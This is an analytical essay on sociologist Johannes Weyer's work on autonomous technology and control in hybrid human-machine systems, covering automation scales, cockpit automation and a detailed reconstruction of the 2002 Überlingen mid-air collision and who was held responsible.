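# Johannes Weyer's "Autonome Technik außer Kontrolle?" and whether complex systems can be governed

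## What was Weyer asking, and what did he mean by autonomous technology?

Johannes Weyer is a German sociologist of technology. In the 2000s he studied what happens to traffic, work and everyday life when machines act without waiting for a human command, as when a car brakes before its driver does or the computers on board two airliners coordinate an avoiding manoeuvre without the controller on the ground. He wanted to know whether people lose control of such technology, and whether anyone can still steer a sociotechnical system (people, organisations, rules and machines that work only in combination) once the machines take part in the decisions. His main example was air traffic, and his main case was the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen.

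Weyer received his doctorate in Marburg in 1983 and his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in Bielefeld in 1991. He became professor of the sociology of technology in Dortmund in 2002. In *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit*, a report on digital change and public safety, Weyer (2017) gives his fields as the steering of complex sociotechnical systems, the interaction of people and machines in highly automated traffic, and network analysis, with a growing use of computer simulation. TU Dortmund's *Neuste Veröffentlichungen* lists studies of automated driving and of trust in mobile apps among his publications from 2019 to 2021. In *Vermenschlichung der Technik*, Weyer (2022) wrote about how people deal with artificial intelligence in everyday life.

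*Autonome Technik außer Kontrolle?* means "Autonomous technology out of control?". No copy of the piece, which dates from about 2007, has turned up, and its exact date, subtitle and place of publication remain unknown. Weyer set out his thinking in other texts from those years, though they may not match this piece. The fullest is *Creating order in hybrid systems* by Weyer and Reineke (2005), in which Weyer wrote the argument and Simone Reineke wrote an appendix on the Überlingen collision. The others are Weyer's *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* (2006); a 2006 Dortmund working paper, *Die Kooperation menschlicher Akteure und nicht-menschlicher Agenten* ("The cooperation of human actors and non-human agents"); and Weyer's *Management hochautomatisierter hybrider Systeme* (2008), on the work of pilots.

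Weyer returned to the question in later work. In a lecture in Wuppertal on 11 May 2016, *Autonome Technik außer Kontrolle* (Weyer 2016), he reused the main title and applied it to the real-time control of complex systems. His subject was now data, because service companies can gather enough of it to generate automated pictures of a system's state and forecasts of what individuals will do, which someone can then use to steer the system while events are still under way. *Die Echtzeitgesellschaft* ("The real-time society"; Weyer 2019) also has a section headed "Technik außer Kontrolle?"

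In the earlier papers, Weyer asked more about systems than about individual devices. He complained that most of the debate at the time concerned one user facing one machine. A navigation device in a single car simply improves that driver's choices. If such devices were linked across all road traffic, the cars' software could negotiate routes locally, or a control centre could direct every vehicle. Either arrangement would change the roles of people and machines, and Weyer expected the change to happen gradually, without anyone having decided on it.

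### Side effects and the second modernity

Worry about control is older than smart devices, and its best-known version in Germany comes from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. In *Risk Society* (published in German in 1986), Beck argued that industrial societies produce hazards along with wealth, and that the hazards grow as industry succeeds. He later used the term second modernity for the stage in which societies must deal with these side effects. Science and administration are by then among the causes of the problems, whereas in the first modernity, that of the industrial nation state, people could believe that improving them would eliminate pollution and accidents.

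Side effects make control difficult partly because nobody planned them and many are hard to see. Detecting radiation or a pesticide residue in food takes instruments, so the public depends on experts, who often belong to the institutions that let the hazard arise. Insurance and compensation had made ordinary industrial accidents manageable, but they depend on the damage being limited in space and time.

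The division of labour makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm. Many firms, offices and laboratories contribute to it, each contribution is lawful or too small to count, and no one stands out as the cause. Beck called this "organised irresponsibility" in a 1988 book. One of his examples was the trial over a lead-crystal factory in Altenstadt, Bavaria, whose dust had visibly fallen on the town. Nobody disputed where the dust came from, but the presence of three other glassworks nearby that emitted the same pollutants counted in favour of the accused.

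Weyer came to the subject of unplanned consequences through his own work with Wolfgang Krohn in the late 1980s, when they developed the idea of society as a laboratory. Engineers cannot find out everything about a new technology beforehand, so they have to try it in real life, where a failed experiment can harm people as well as refute a hypothesis. Weyer and Reineke report that case studies from aviation, road traffic and military technology suggested to Weyer that a revolutionary technology usually needs about 15 years of such experiments before it works well enough.

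The trial also changes the society around it. Weyer cited the French sociologist Bruno Latour's example of Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which worked on farms only after farmers had changed their practices. Computerised airliner cockpits likewise required a new agreement on what the pilot and the autopilot each do and who is responsible for which part. Pilots learned some of the new rules from manuals and the rest only by flying. Weyer saw the mass release of smart devices as another such experiment, whose effects nobody could assess in advance.

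Beck's typical hazards, though, were substances. A toxic dust does not select among courses of action, and the devices that interested Weyer do.

### Devices that sense, exchange data and act

Weyer used "autonomous technology" to mean technology that acts without waiting for a human command, exchanges information with other components and perceives its surroundings through its own sensors. His everyday example is a car's brake assistant, which detects danger faster than a person can and then prepares or carries out the braking. He attributed the "intelligence" of such a device mainly to its sensing. He considered computing power alone insufficient because the device must identify the objects around it before it can respond appropriately.

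This notion of autonomy is deliberately modest. Weyer drew on the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had tried to program a robot to move through a building by storing every conceivable situation in a central processor. The attempts failed because the robot could not cope with changes of light and shadow during the day, and calculating one step would have taken minutes. The alternative was to remove the central processor and combine many simple units, each with its own sensors and a rule such as "if an object is near, stop, turn by some angle, go on". These robots moved about nimbly, although no single unit had an overview of the building. Their capable behaviour arose from how the units worked together.

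Weyer was impatient with the forecasts of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected superior robots to replace humanity. In 2005 he saw little evidence for that, and he thought the dispute was a distraction. Devices that were far less intelligent than people, but good at simple tasks, were already entering society in large numbers, and they could take control of parts of it without ever becoming humanlike. This point does not depend on his low estimate of machine intelligence, because a more intelligent device in the same position would raise the same issue.

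These devices were part of ubiquitous computing, the vision of small networked computers built into everyday objects and working unnoticed. The computer scientist Mark Weiser had outlined it in 1991. People would think about computers as little as they think about electricity when they switch on a lamp. In time they would not need the switch, because the room would detect them entering. The computer scientist Friedemann Mattern developed the vision further and discussed its problems, and Weyer took several examples from him.

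The best of them concerns a coffee machine. In Weyer and Reineke's version, it starts brewing a few minutes after its owner's first visit to the bathroom, searches the internet for special offers on the owner's favourite coffee and downloads software updates. One day it also orders expensive spring water from the Apennines because the water in the house is poor. It is unclear who has to pay, since the owner gave no order and the manufacturer may never have foreseen this purchase. Weyer adds in a footnote that the data link runs both ways, so unless the owner installs some protection, a manufacturer or coffee retailer could use it to collect data and intervene in the home.

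A second, less comic example is the "virtual dad", a device that monitors a young woman's driving to prevent risks and keep the insurance premium low. It serves someone other than the driver and passes information to third parties. Mattern called such objects disloyal, and Weyer counted them as a substantial loss of control. Weyer also saw no way to resolve the conflict with privacy, because the system's performance depends on a hidden exchange of data that stricter data protection restricts.

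Weyer also feared for people's ability to learn. A driver plans to stop after work at a pizza restaurant beyond the kindergarten, but discovers that it sells no takeaway food after seven. The driver learns from the failed plan and comes earlier the next day. But if the car's screen advertised a pizza yesterday and offers none today, and the electronic speed limit at the kindergarten has dropped from 40 to 30 km/h, the driver cannot tell why. The children may be putting on a play for their parents, or a sensor may have mistaken a cat for a visitor. The driver therefore has no stable basis for planning or learning. Weyer concluded that systems built to spare people every failure also prevent them from learning.

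That thought experiment works only if the reasons stay hidden. If the car displayed the cause of the new speed limit, the driver could learn a lot from it. Weyer's one real case is the dynamic pricing system that the German railway company Deutsche Bahn introduced in December 2002. By his account, fares changed every few hours. Passengers became confused, many stopped taking the train, and the company withdrew the system in July 2003. This fits his claim that people need predictable surroundings. But the passengers had noticed the change and forced the company to back down, which would have been much harder with devices that work unnoticed.

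### Who acts in a hybrid system?

Weyer calls a system hybrid when human and non-human decision makers act together in it. He reserves "actors" for the people and "agents" for the machines. If a car stops just short of a child, an onlooker cannot tell whether the driver, the brake assistant or both braked. According to Weyer and Reineke, one can say only that the system of driver, brake assistant and other devices has made a decision. Aircraft present the same difficulty, since the pilot, the autopilot or both may be flying the plane. Weyer adds that trained pilots also encounter unexpected effects.

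In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and action"), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer challenged classical sociology's view that only human beings act and that machines merely function. They argued that much human behaviour is habit, drive or reaction, and that its social results are often unintended. Machines have also become less rigid. The first industrial robots repeated a fixed program, the next generation selected the right program from a stored repertoire, and service robots now correct their course as they move among people.

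Their own car example shows how closely the parts can interlock. With an intelligent brake, the pressure on the pedal no longer goes straight to the wheels. An on-board computer first takes hundredths of a second to compare the car's speed, its weight and the friction at all four wheels. It then turns the driver's command into a new one that avoids a skid. Control of the action lies partly with the driver and partly with chips and programs. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer grant that machines do not act as people do, but they reject an all-or-nothing concept of action. They replace it with a three-level scale, which Weyer and Reineke set out as follows.

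The lowest level is causality, the ability to bring about a change. At this level, Weyer sees almost no difference between a dishwasher and a well-behaved husband. The next is contingency, the ability to choose among alternatives, which an autopilot has. The highest is intentionality, the ability to control one's behaviour and give it a meaning, as when a driver brakes to spare a child. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer treat intention as something that people ascribe, to others and to themselves, when they interpret behaviour. We say that the driver meant to stop, but we do not yet say this of a brake assistant. They regard this ascription as a social practice for sociologists to observe, and they leave open what machines ultimately are.

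The approach has a clear advantage for research, because one can study who ascribes what to whom without first settling whether machines have minds. Its drawback is that two stops that look identical to a bystander may differ in accountability, which matters most to a court. A driver can explain afterwards why she braked, and can stand trial if she failed to, but a brake assistant can do neither.

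Weyer thought Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scheme was powerful, but he objected that it set no standard for which hybrid systems are desirable. To them, any division of work between people and machines seems possible, neither side has a privileged position, and the sociologist's job is to observe with an open mind how the two divide the work. Weyer found this too optimistic because they had not examined what happens when people and machines actually confront each other, and had assumed that knowledge of human societies carries over to societies of software agents. He wanted to judge the alternatives by a criterion that would protect achievements such as the freedom to act on one's own intentions and the principles of data protection.

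In defence of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, a scale that describes who does what need not also prescribe who should do it. A researcher who decided beforehand which arrangement was desirable might miss how a real one works. Still, somebody has to choose between arrangements, and the scale does not help them. Weyer himself did little more than name the goods at stake. He did not say, for instance, how much freedom one may give up for a brake that saves a child.

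Weyer's examples raise three questions. The first is who decides when a driver and a brake assistant stop a car together. The second is who is responsible for the result when a coffee machine orders spring water. The third is who, if anyone, can steer a large number of devices that coordinate themselves and produce behaviour nobody foresaw. Weyer asked whether an outsider could still intervene at any point in such a system.

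## Does control pass from people to machines?

When a driver and a brake assistant stop a car together, they share the decision. Weyer thought the machine's share was growing without most people noticing. He explained why in his 2008 paper on the work of pilots, starting with the motives of designers. In traffic and other safety-critical fields, designers treat people as a possible source of disturbance, so anyone who wants a perfectly safe system has a reason to move decisions from people to machines. People are left to watch the machine and do what it cannot. The autopilot already flies an airliner most of the time, and in Weyer's view the pilot had been reduced to an observer.

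The relationship between people and machines changes as well. An operator can precisely steer a machine that only follows commands and programs. But if the machine assesses the situation and selects a response, the operator has to take into account what it will do. Weyer concluded that technology was turning from a tool into a partner that shares in decisions. He expected people and machines to act side by side, together and at times against each other.

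These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a pilot who only watches and fills gaps is not much of a partner. Weyer gives both on neighbouring pages without saying which he considers more typical, but the scale of automation he borrowed helps to distinguish them.

### One braking manoeuvre

The scale comes from Klaus-Peter Timpe and Kolrep, who worked on human-machine systems in Berlin. It breaks a decision into four tasks: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each mode assigns each task to the human, the computer or both. Weyer prints six of the scale's ten modes and gives no worked example. Suppose, then, a car is travelling at 50 km/h through a town when a child steps out from between parked cars.

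| Mode | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements | What happens in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | driver | driver | driver | driver | The driver sees the child and brakes without help. |
| 2 Action support | both | driver | driver | both | A sensor also detects the child. The driver decides to brake and the computer increases the braking force. |
| 5 Decision support | both | both | driver | computer | The computer proposes an emergency stop and carries it out once the driver confirms. |
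| 6 Blended decision making | both | both | both | computer | The computer brakes unless the driver vetoes it. |
| 8 Automated decision making | both | both | computer | computer | The computer chooses between braking and swerving. It reports what it did only if the driver asks. |
| 10 Full automation | computer | computer | computer | computer | The car brakes or swerves, whatever the driver does. |

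(Weyer's own gloss on mode 2 is that the computer offers a complete set of options, which contradicts his entry for who generates them. The example follows the entry.)

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. A driver who needs one second to read and confirm a proposal may already have hit the child, so mode 5 is useless here, and the driver can seldom use the veto in mode 6. On a motorway, with ten seconds to consider a suggested lane change, the same two modes would give the driver a real say. Whether drivers can use the authority the scale gives them therefore depends on the time available. The machine can fairly be called a "partner" in modes 5 and 6, but by mode 8 the driver can only watch, and emergencies push designers towards that end of the scale.

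Drivers may not know which mode the car was just in. Weyer argued that after a car gets safely round an icy bend, an untrained driver may have no clear idea how much they contributed. This makes it harder to judge how well they drive.

### Who adapts to whom?

In the 2005 paper, Weyer and Reineke go further and consider a reversal of roles. People used to act strategically, weighing the circumstances and what others would probably do, estimating their chances of success, and revising the plan when it failed. Machines only adapted to current conditions. But if networked devices shape people's surroundings, and the system's internal dynamics keep changing those surroundings, people have less and less room to make their own plans. Machines might then behave like strategic actors, while people adapt to the roles they are given. Weyer wrote that this "may" happen, but offered no measure for telling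 whether it had.

The driver who could not work out why yesterday's speed limit and pizza offer had gone is in this position. In this example, Weyer draws on the sociologist Uwe Schimank's idea that people can pursue goals only if they have some certainty about how others will behave. Weyer added that learning also needs some disorder, such as spare capacity and chance meetings with people who have other interests. A system tuned for performance would probably remove both.

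People have always adapted to their tools, though. In Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (2019), Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer discusses an old example from the sociologist Hans Freyer. A thirsty hiker can cup his hands to fit a narrow cleft in the rock. Using a bowl saves him that effort, but he has to accept the bowl's shape. Weyer similarly had to adapt to a new car. For weeks he kept tapping the spot on the steering wheel where his old car had the button for switching off cruise control, until the new layout became routine.

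In that case he adapted and learned because the new button stayed where it was. So adaptation alone does not make the role reversal new. It would be new only if people had to adapt to something that keeps changing for reasons they cannot see. This makes the thesis narrower than Weyer's phrasing suggests. It would apply to an opaque system that resets prices or speed limits every hour, but hardly to a washing machine.

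His claim about learning is stronger for professional operators than for drivers looking for somewhere to eat. Automation removes the situations in which operators could gain experience, but they still have to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Peter Brödner, in another chapter of the Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić volume, reports that people need seven to ten seconds to get their bearings when they suddenly have to take over. In ten seconds a car at 150 km/h travels about 400 metres, possibly with neither the driver nor the machine in control.

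### What happened in the cockpit

Aviation has tested the monitoring role for longer than any other field. Weyer's 2022 paper discusses the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. Its pilots' commands go first to an on-board computer, which calculates the appropriate settings and prevents the aircraft from exceeding fixed limits. The pilots were supposed to supervise this system and correct its errors.

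A series of crashes followed in the 1990s. By Weyer's account, an A320 crashed under automated control on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992 while the crew were unaware of what was happening. At Warsaw in September 1993, the system blocked actions that would normally have let the pilots handle the situation. Airbus and the rest of the industry then cautiously scaled back their most ambitious automation plans. When an A320 got into difficulty in a storm at Hamburg in March 2008, the pilots were allowed to switch to manual control and narrowly avoided a catastrophe.

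Weyer says several problems remain. Pilots with nothing to do for hours over the Atlantic lose their alertness and often trust the system too much. They also get confused about which mode the system is in, partly because it changes modes by itself, as when it switches from flight mode to ground mode at touchdown.

Boeing had a reputation for leaving final decisions to the pilot, but two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design and mounted them further forward, which produced extra lift. A program called MCAS compensated for this by adjusting the aircraft's trim in the background. When it received faulty signals, it destabilised the aircraft and counteracted the pilots' attempts to correct it. Boeing had not properly told pilots that the system existed, how it worked or how to switch it off.

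These cases support Weyer's claim that people and machines can work against each other, but they do not show that less automation is always safer. Weyer himself says that on-board computers have made flying safer, and he notes that the A320's built-in limits were meant to make it almost impossible for a pilot to crash the aircraft on purpose. The industry loosened some of those limits from the 1990s to give pilots more authority. He writes that the crash of a Germanwings Airbus in France in March 2015 proved that such protections could be circumvented. For roads, he imagines 30 deaths a year with autonomous cars instead of the present 3,000 or so. He gives no calculation for the figure, but if it were even roughly right, many people would gladly let the car drive.

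Whether people feel they have lost control is a separate question from whether they have lost it. Pilots told Weyer that they still actively fly a Boeing and enjoy doing so, but that in an Airbus they feel the computer is flying them. These were personal conversations, so they cannot show how common the feeling is. The feeling also doesn't show who was actually in control. A 737 MAX pilot who had never heard of MCAS could feel fully in charge until it intervened. An Airbus pilot may feel superfluous and still know exactly how to switch to manual.

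### Can an autonomous machine still be a tool?

Schulz-Schaeffer's chapter contains a serious objection to Weyer's step from tool to partner, although he did not write it as a reply. He starts with someone making filter coffee by hand, who boils the water and pours it on a little at a time so that the filter does not overflow. A coffee machine takes over boiling the water, pouring it and regulating the flow, but the purpose remains the person's.

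In Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, Schulz-Schaeffer distinguishes steering an action from having it under control, which Weyer tends to treat as the same thing. Steering means keeping an action to its plan. Having it under control means being able to see whether it is going to plan, and to intervene if it is not. The owner of the coffee machine has handed over the steering but kept control, because she knows how to make coffee and will notice if something goes wrong.

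Control is harder to keep when the machine is better at the job than its user. A banknote counter gets through a thousand notes a minute, so a cashier can test it beforehand but has to trust the count as it runs. A navigation device also takes over part of the planning. It may have data on a closed road or a traffic jam and choose a route that the driver would have rejected, and that route may be the better one. Schulz-Schaeffer compares this with hiring a lawyer, whom we allow to plan our defence because they can pursue our interests better than we can. On his account, autonomy describes how people and devices divide up an action, and a device can have a good deal of it and still be an instrument for somebody's ends.

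If he is right, steering began to pass to machines long before anyone called them smart, and Weyer was wrong to treat "instrument" and "co-decider" as successive stages, since a navigation device is both at once.

Weyer's best answer to Schulz-Schaeffer is to ask whose instrument the technology is. Schulz-Schaeffer deliberately confines himself to technology that people use for their own purposes. That excludes the "virtual dad", which passes on information about a young driver, and MCAS, which adjusted the trim without the pilots knowing it existed. Schulz-Schaeffer also concedes that people who delegate planning delegate some choices about ends as well. A route planner may select a faster train connection with a tighter change, for example, and a traveller who cares most about arriving on time finds this out only after setting off.

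Brödner objects to the word "autonomous". He argues that autonomy means making one's own rules, which no computer does. An artificial neural network, for example, consists of simple, connected computing units, and during training a procedure written by its developers adjusts the strength of the connections. The network's structure, the procedure and the data determine everything it does, even when nobody can trace how. Brödner would call such systems adaptive automata. He credits their developers with their successes, including AlphaGo's victories over the world's best players of the board game Go.

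This counts against terms like "partner" and "strategic actor", which suggest that the machine has aims. It counts less against Weyer's modest definition of autonomy, which did not require a device to make its own rules. Weyer also wrote that these systems "apparently" have the capacity to act. Even a system whose program strictly determines each step is out of control in Schulz-Schaeffer's sense if nobody can foresee what it will do or notice in time that it is going wrong.

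Brödner accepts this. He describes workers who have to rely on systems that respond differently in similar situations, and he expects these workers to suffer lasting strain because they lose control of their tools. He cites a 2007 text by Weyer to support his points about taking over from automation. He concludes that such systems are difficult or even impossible to use as instruments, which contradicts Schulz-Schaeffer's position later in the same book.

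Their disagreement depends largely on how a system fails. One of Brödner's examples is a face recognition system that mistook a man in patterned glasses for the actress Milla Jovovich, with a stated accuracy of 87.9 per cent. People can accept a banknote counter without understanding how it works, because tests give them a fair idea of how often it goes wrong. Such trust is much harder to justify when glasses can cause an error that no user would have thought to test for.

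Brödner's emphasis on developers also raises doubt about whether control passes "from people to machines". Weyer and Reineke gave a partial answer in 2005. Every technical system has a border between what people do and what machines do, and automation moves that border without abolishing it. Somebody still has to decide whether an aircraft is cruising or landing, or whether a situation is routine or an emergency, and choose the appropriate mode. In a fully automated aircraft, software engineers have made that choice in advance. They are not on board to check whether it fits the situation on the day, and Weyer points out that they have no practical experience of flying. Much of the control that seems to pass from pilots to machines therefore passes to engineers and their employers.

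### More human machines

By 2022 Weyer was putting the matter differently. Artificial intelligence was supposed to let machines manage without people, but he argued that it would have the opposite effect and that technology would have to become more human.

Weyer's example is a pedestrian at a zebra crossing. With a human driver, a glance and a wave usually settle who goes first. An autonomous car would have to recognise the person, work out what they intend, predict what will happen next and signal what it is going to do. Mercedes proposed that its F015 test vehicle use a front display to do this, or project a zebra crossing onto the road. The difficulty arose on a Mercedes test drive from Mannheim to Pforzheim in 2013, when a pedestrian gestured to the car to go first and the safety driver had to step in.

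People inside the car also want to know what is going on. Weyer cites Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, whose vehicles show passengers how they register the traffic and what they will do next. In his view, machines must be able to take part in social interaction but need not look like people. He leaves open whether society should want to live with such machines.

Weyer shows convincingly that people and machines still interact after the driver becomes a passenger, but he shows much less about control. Even if a car interprets a pedestrian's behavior perfectly, the pedestrian does not control the car. Weyer also accepts that at the highest level of driving automation, human intervention would be neither necessary nor possible. People would then still be indispensable as participants in traffic, but they would no longer drive.

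Weyer also mentions alternatives to humanlike machines. Cities could give robotaxis their own lanes, or pedestrians could wear devices that negotiate with the cars. A smartwatch might vibrate when a car approaches and use colours to confirm virtual "eye contact" with it. People would then be equipping themselves to suit the car, which comes close to the role reversal of 2005.

### The debate about replacement

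Weyer called the debate about robots replacing humanity a distraction from much simpler devices, but he did not doubt that robots would become more humanlike, or that some would replace workers, for example in health services. Weyer and Reineke thought a machine should be measured by its performance, meaning whether it could act as well as people or better, and not by its shape or brain power.

One premise of that argument no longer holds for the general-purpose AI agents of 2026. Weyer's devices were individually "stupid" and achieved something remarkable only as a network, whereas a single agent can now plan and complete a long piece of work such as writing and testing software. Brödner's 2019 view that AI methods transfer poorly between tasks has not held up either. Weyer's preference for judging machines by performance rather than resemblance to humans remains more convincing, since an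 agent does not need a human shape or mind to take over a task. But judging by performance also makes it harder to dismiss replacement as a distraction. The brake assistant took over one of the driver's decisions, but an agent that can do most of a job may leave its user with little to do except monitor it, and the user may no longer be practised enough to spot its mistakes.

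## What did the Überlingen collision show about control and responsibility?

Late on 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a working device designed to prevent such collisions. Weyer chose the accident as his main case because people and machines had shared the decisions, and because he believed the device had contributed to the disaster.

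Weyer's papers give different figures for the time left to prevent the collision, 43 seconds in one place and 50 in another. The best source for the times is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, who had the flight recorders from both aircraft. Its timeline probably explains both figures, since the first warning sounded in the cockpits 50 seconds before the collision and the controller began his order 43 seconds before it.

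### How TCAS works

The device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), relies on transponders, which are radios that reply automatically to queries. A TCAS computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply, and finds its direction with a special antenna. The reply also contains the other aircraft's altitude. Every second, the computer recalculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest to each other.

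At cruising height, the crew hear a warning, "traffic, traffic", about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. If they are still due to pass too close at about 35 seconds, TCAS commands the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the commands so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The pilot must switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. The machine chooses the action and the pilot carries it out. This combination is not among the six modes of automation that Weyer lists.

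In 2002, the controller did not automatically receive these commands. Under the rules at the time, once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller had to stop directing that aircraft and was no longer responsible for keeping it clear of others. This handover of control depended on the crew making a radio call during an emergency.

### The night of 1 July 2002

Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. Two were on duty that night, but at about 23:15 one left for a break that normally lasted until early morning. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller had an assistant who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

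Technicians were working on the system at the time. The radar was running in a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know that the alert was off. The technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres, and the backup line was faulty.

Then a delayed Airbus approached nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to guide it from a second desk on a different radio frequency, and he tried seven times to telephone the airport. Meanwhile, a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels had climbed to 36,000 feet. A Russian Tupolev taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona was at the same height, crossing the Boeing's course at a right angle. More than 40 of the passengers were schoolchildren, according to Swissinfo's *Crash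 report blames controller and Russian pilots*.

The BFU reconstructed the last two minutes as follows.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 134 | The Tupolev crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display, about 50 km away. |
| 128 | An alert warned controllers in Karlsruhe. They then tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. |
| 103 | The last moment at which a normal order to descend would have kept the aircraft the required distance apart. |
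| 50 | Both crews heard "traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The Zurich controller began to order the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | As he finished, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft started to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeated his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledged it. |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster. Its crew complied. |
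| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent by radio. The controller did not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor was in command, and the captain he was supervising was flying. The copilot, who had no official function on this flight, pointed out the command to climb when it came. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot mentioned the climb command again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody responded.

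Weyer and Reineke tell this differently in the main text of their paper, where the TCAS commands come before the controller's order and it is the pilot flying who wants to follow TCAS. Reineke's appendix gives the order of events correctly. The order matters because the crew were already starting to descend when the second, conflicting instruction arrived, rather than receiving both and then choosing between them. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

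The controller thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so he could not have seen the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

The Boeing's crew reported late for ordinary reasons. The copilot had just gone to the lavatory, so the captain had to fly the manoeuvre alone, and then the controller's exchange with the Tupolev blocked the frequency.

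### Which system should a pilot trust?

Weyer thought the deeper cause was that aviation had added a second safety system without connecting it to the first. In the older system, a controller with an overview gives orders and pilots follow them. With TCAS, two aircraft coordinate how to avoid each other without the controller. Weyer argued that pilots, who once had to judge whether another aircraft was on a collision course, must now decide which of two conflicting safety systems to trust. He called this a "second-order decision". He found it paradoxical that so much automation had brought back the human decision maker, under greater uncertainty than before.

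The flight data strongly support this diagnosis, because either system would probably have prevented the collision on its own. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft would probably also have avoided each other if both crews had obeyed only the controller. The Boeing had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the vertical distance required in that airspace. The controller's order was late, but it led to a collision only because the Boeing descended too.

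The "return" of the human decision maker is less convincing. Weyer writes in the same paper that before TCAS, pilots had no instruments for forming their own picture of the traffic and followed the controller blindly. If so, TCAS gave pilots a decision that had previously belonged to the controller, rather than returning one to them. The BFU also concluded that neither crew could have judged the danger visually in time that night, with the aircraft closing at about 365 metres a second.

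Better information did not help the Tupolev crew much. They watched the Boeing on their display for more than a minute before the first warning and knew it was at their altitude. Weyer treats this independent view of traffic as one of the main things TCAS gave pilots. But the BFU says the display was not designed for this use and that no procedures existed for it.

### What the pilots had learned

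Weyer also blamed a clash between two safety cultures. By his account, American procedures, which the Boeing crew followed, required pilots to obey TCAS in an emergency, while Russian procedures gave the controller final authority. The claim about Russian procedures is weaker than it looks, because Weyer and Reineke took much of it from a 2002 text by an author called Venik and warn in a footnote that they could not establish the text's reliability. They thought Venik was well informed but too single-minded about who was to blame.

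According to the same source, the designers of TCAS originally wanted to eliminate ground control and send the commands directly to the autopilot. Weyer repeats this claim in his 2008 paper without the warning.

The BFU found the Tupolev's flight manual inconsistent. One passage ranked the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. Another prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The manual therefore contained both support for what the instructor did and a rule the copilot could have cited against it.

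The international rules were not much better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets standards for air travel, told pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but did so in a mainly technical annex. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that, as a result, national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted the required procedure differently.

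Neither crew had practised in a simulator for a TCAS command that contradicted a controller. The Tupolev crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator, and the Boeing crew's simulator exercises did not include such a conflict.

A near miss in Japan shows that the problem wasn't limited to Russian habits. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend although TCAS had commanded a climb, while the other aircraft descended as its TCAS required. The two planes narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people were injured. So Weyer was right to look beyond individual error, even though his contrast between American and Russian pilots was too simple.

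### Who was responsible?

Weyer and Reineke wrote that a pilot with seconds to choose between two safety systems takes full responsibility for the choice. But Weyer also thought it was hard to distinguish a person's contribution to a result from a machine's.

At Überlingen, unlike in the case of the car on the icy bend, it was fairly clear who did what. The investigators could establish, almost to the second, who had given each order and who had moved which control. They found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. It was much harder to decide whose failure mattered most.

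The recorders showed that the Russian crew had started down as the controller was finishing his first order and were slow only to confirm it by radio. The first public explanation was therefore unfair to them. A day after the crash, PBS News Hour's *Midair Collision Over Germany Kills At Least 71* (2002) reported the Swiss controllers' statement that the pilots had been slow to react to their orders.

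The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew continued to descend against the TCAS command. It also named systemic causes. Regulators had integrated TCAS poorly into aviation, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and Skyguide's management had not kept all its workstations staffed at night or stopped the practice of leaving one controller alone. By law, the BFU's purpose was to prevent further accidents, and it did not assign blame or liability. Swissinfo still reported that the BFU had blamed the controller and the Russian pilots.

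Neither the pilots nor the controller stood trial. The pilots died in the collision, and in February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees. In September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four managers of negligent homicide and acquitted the other four employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth received a fine.

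The court could hold particular managers responsible because an identifiable company had employed the controller and organised his night shift. This outcome counts against the idea that the whole burden falls on the pilot, and shows that a division of labour does not always lead to Beck's "organised irresponsibility".

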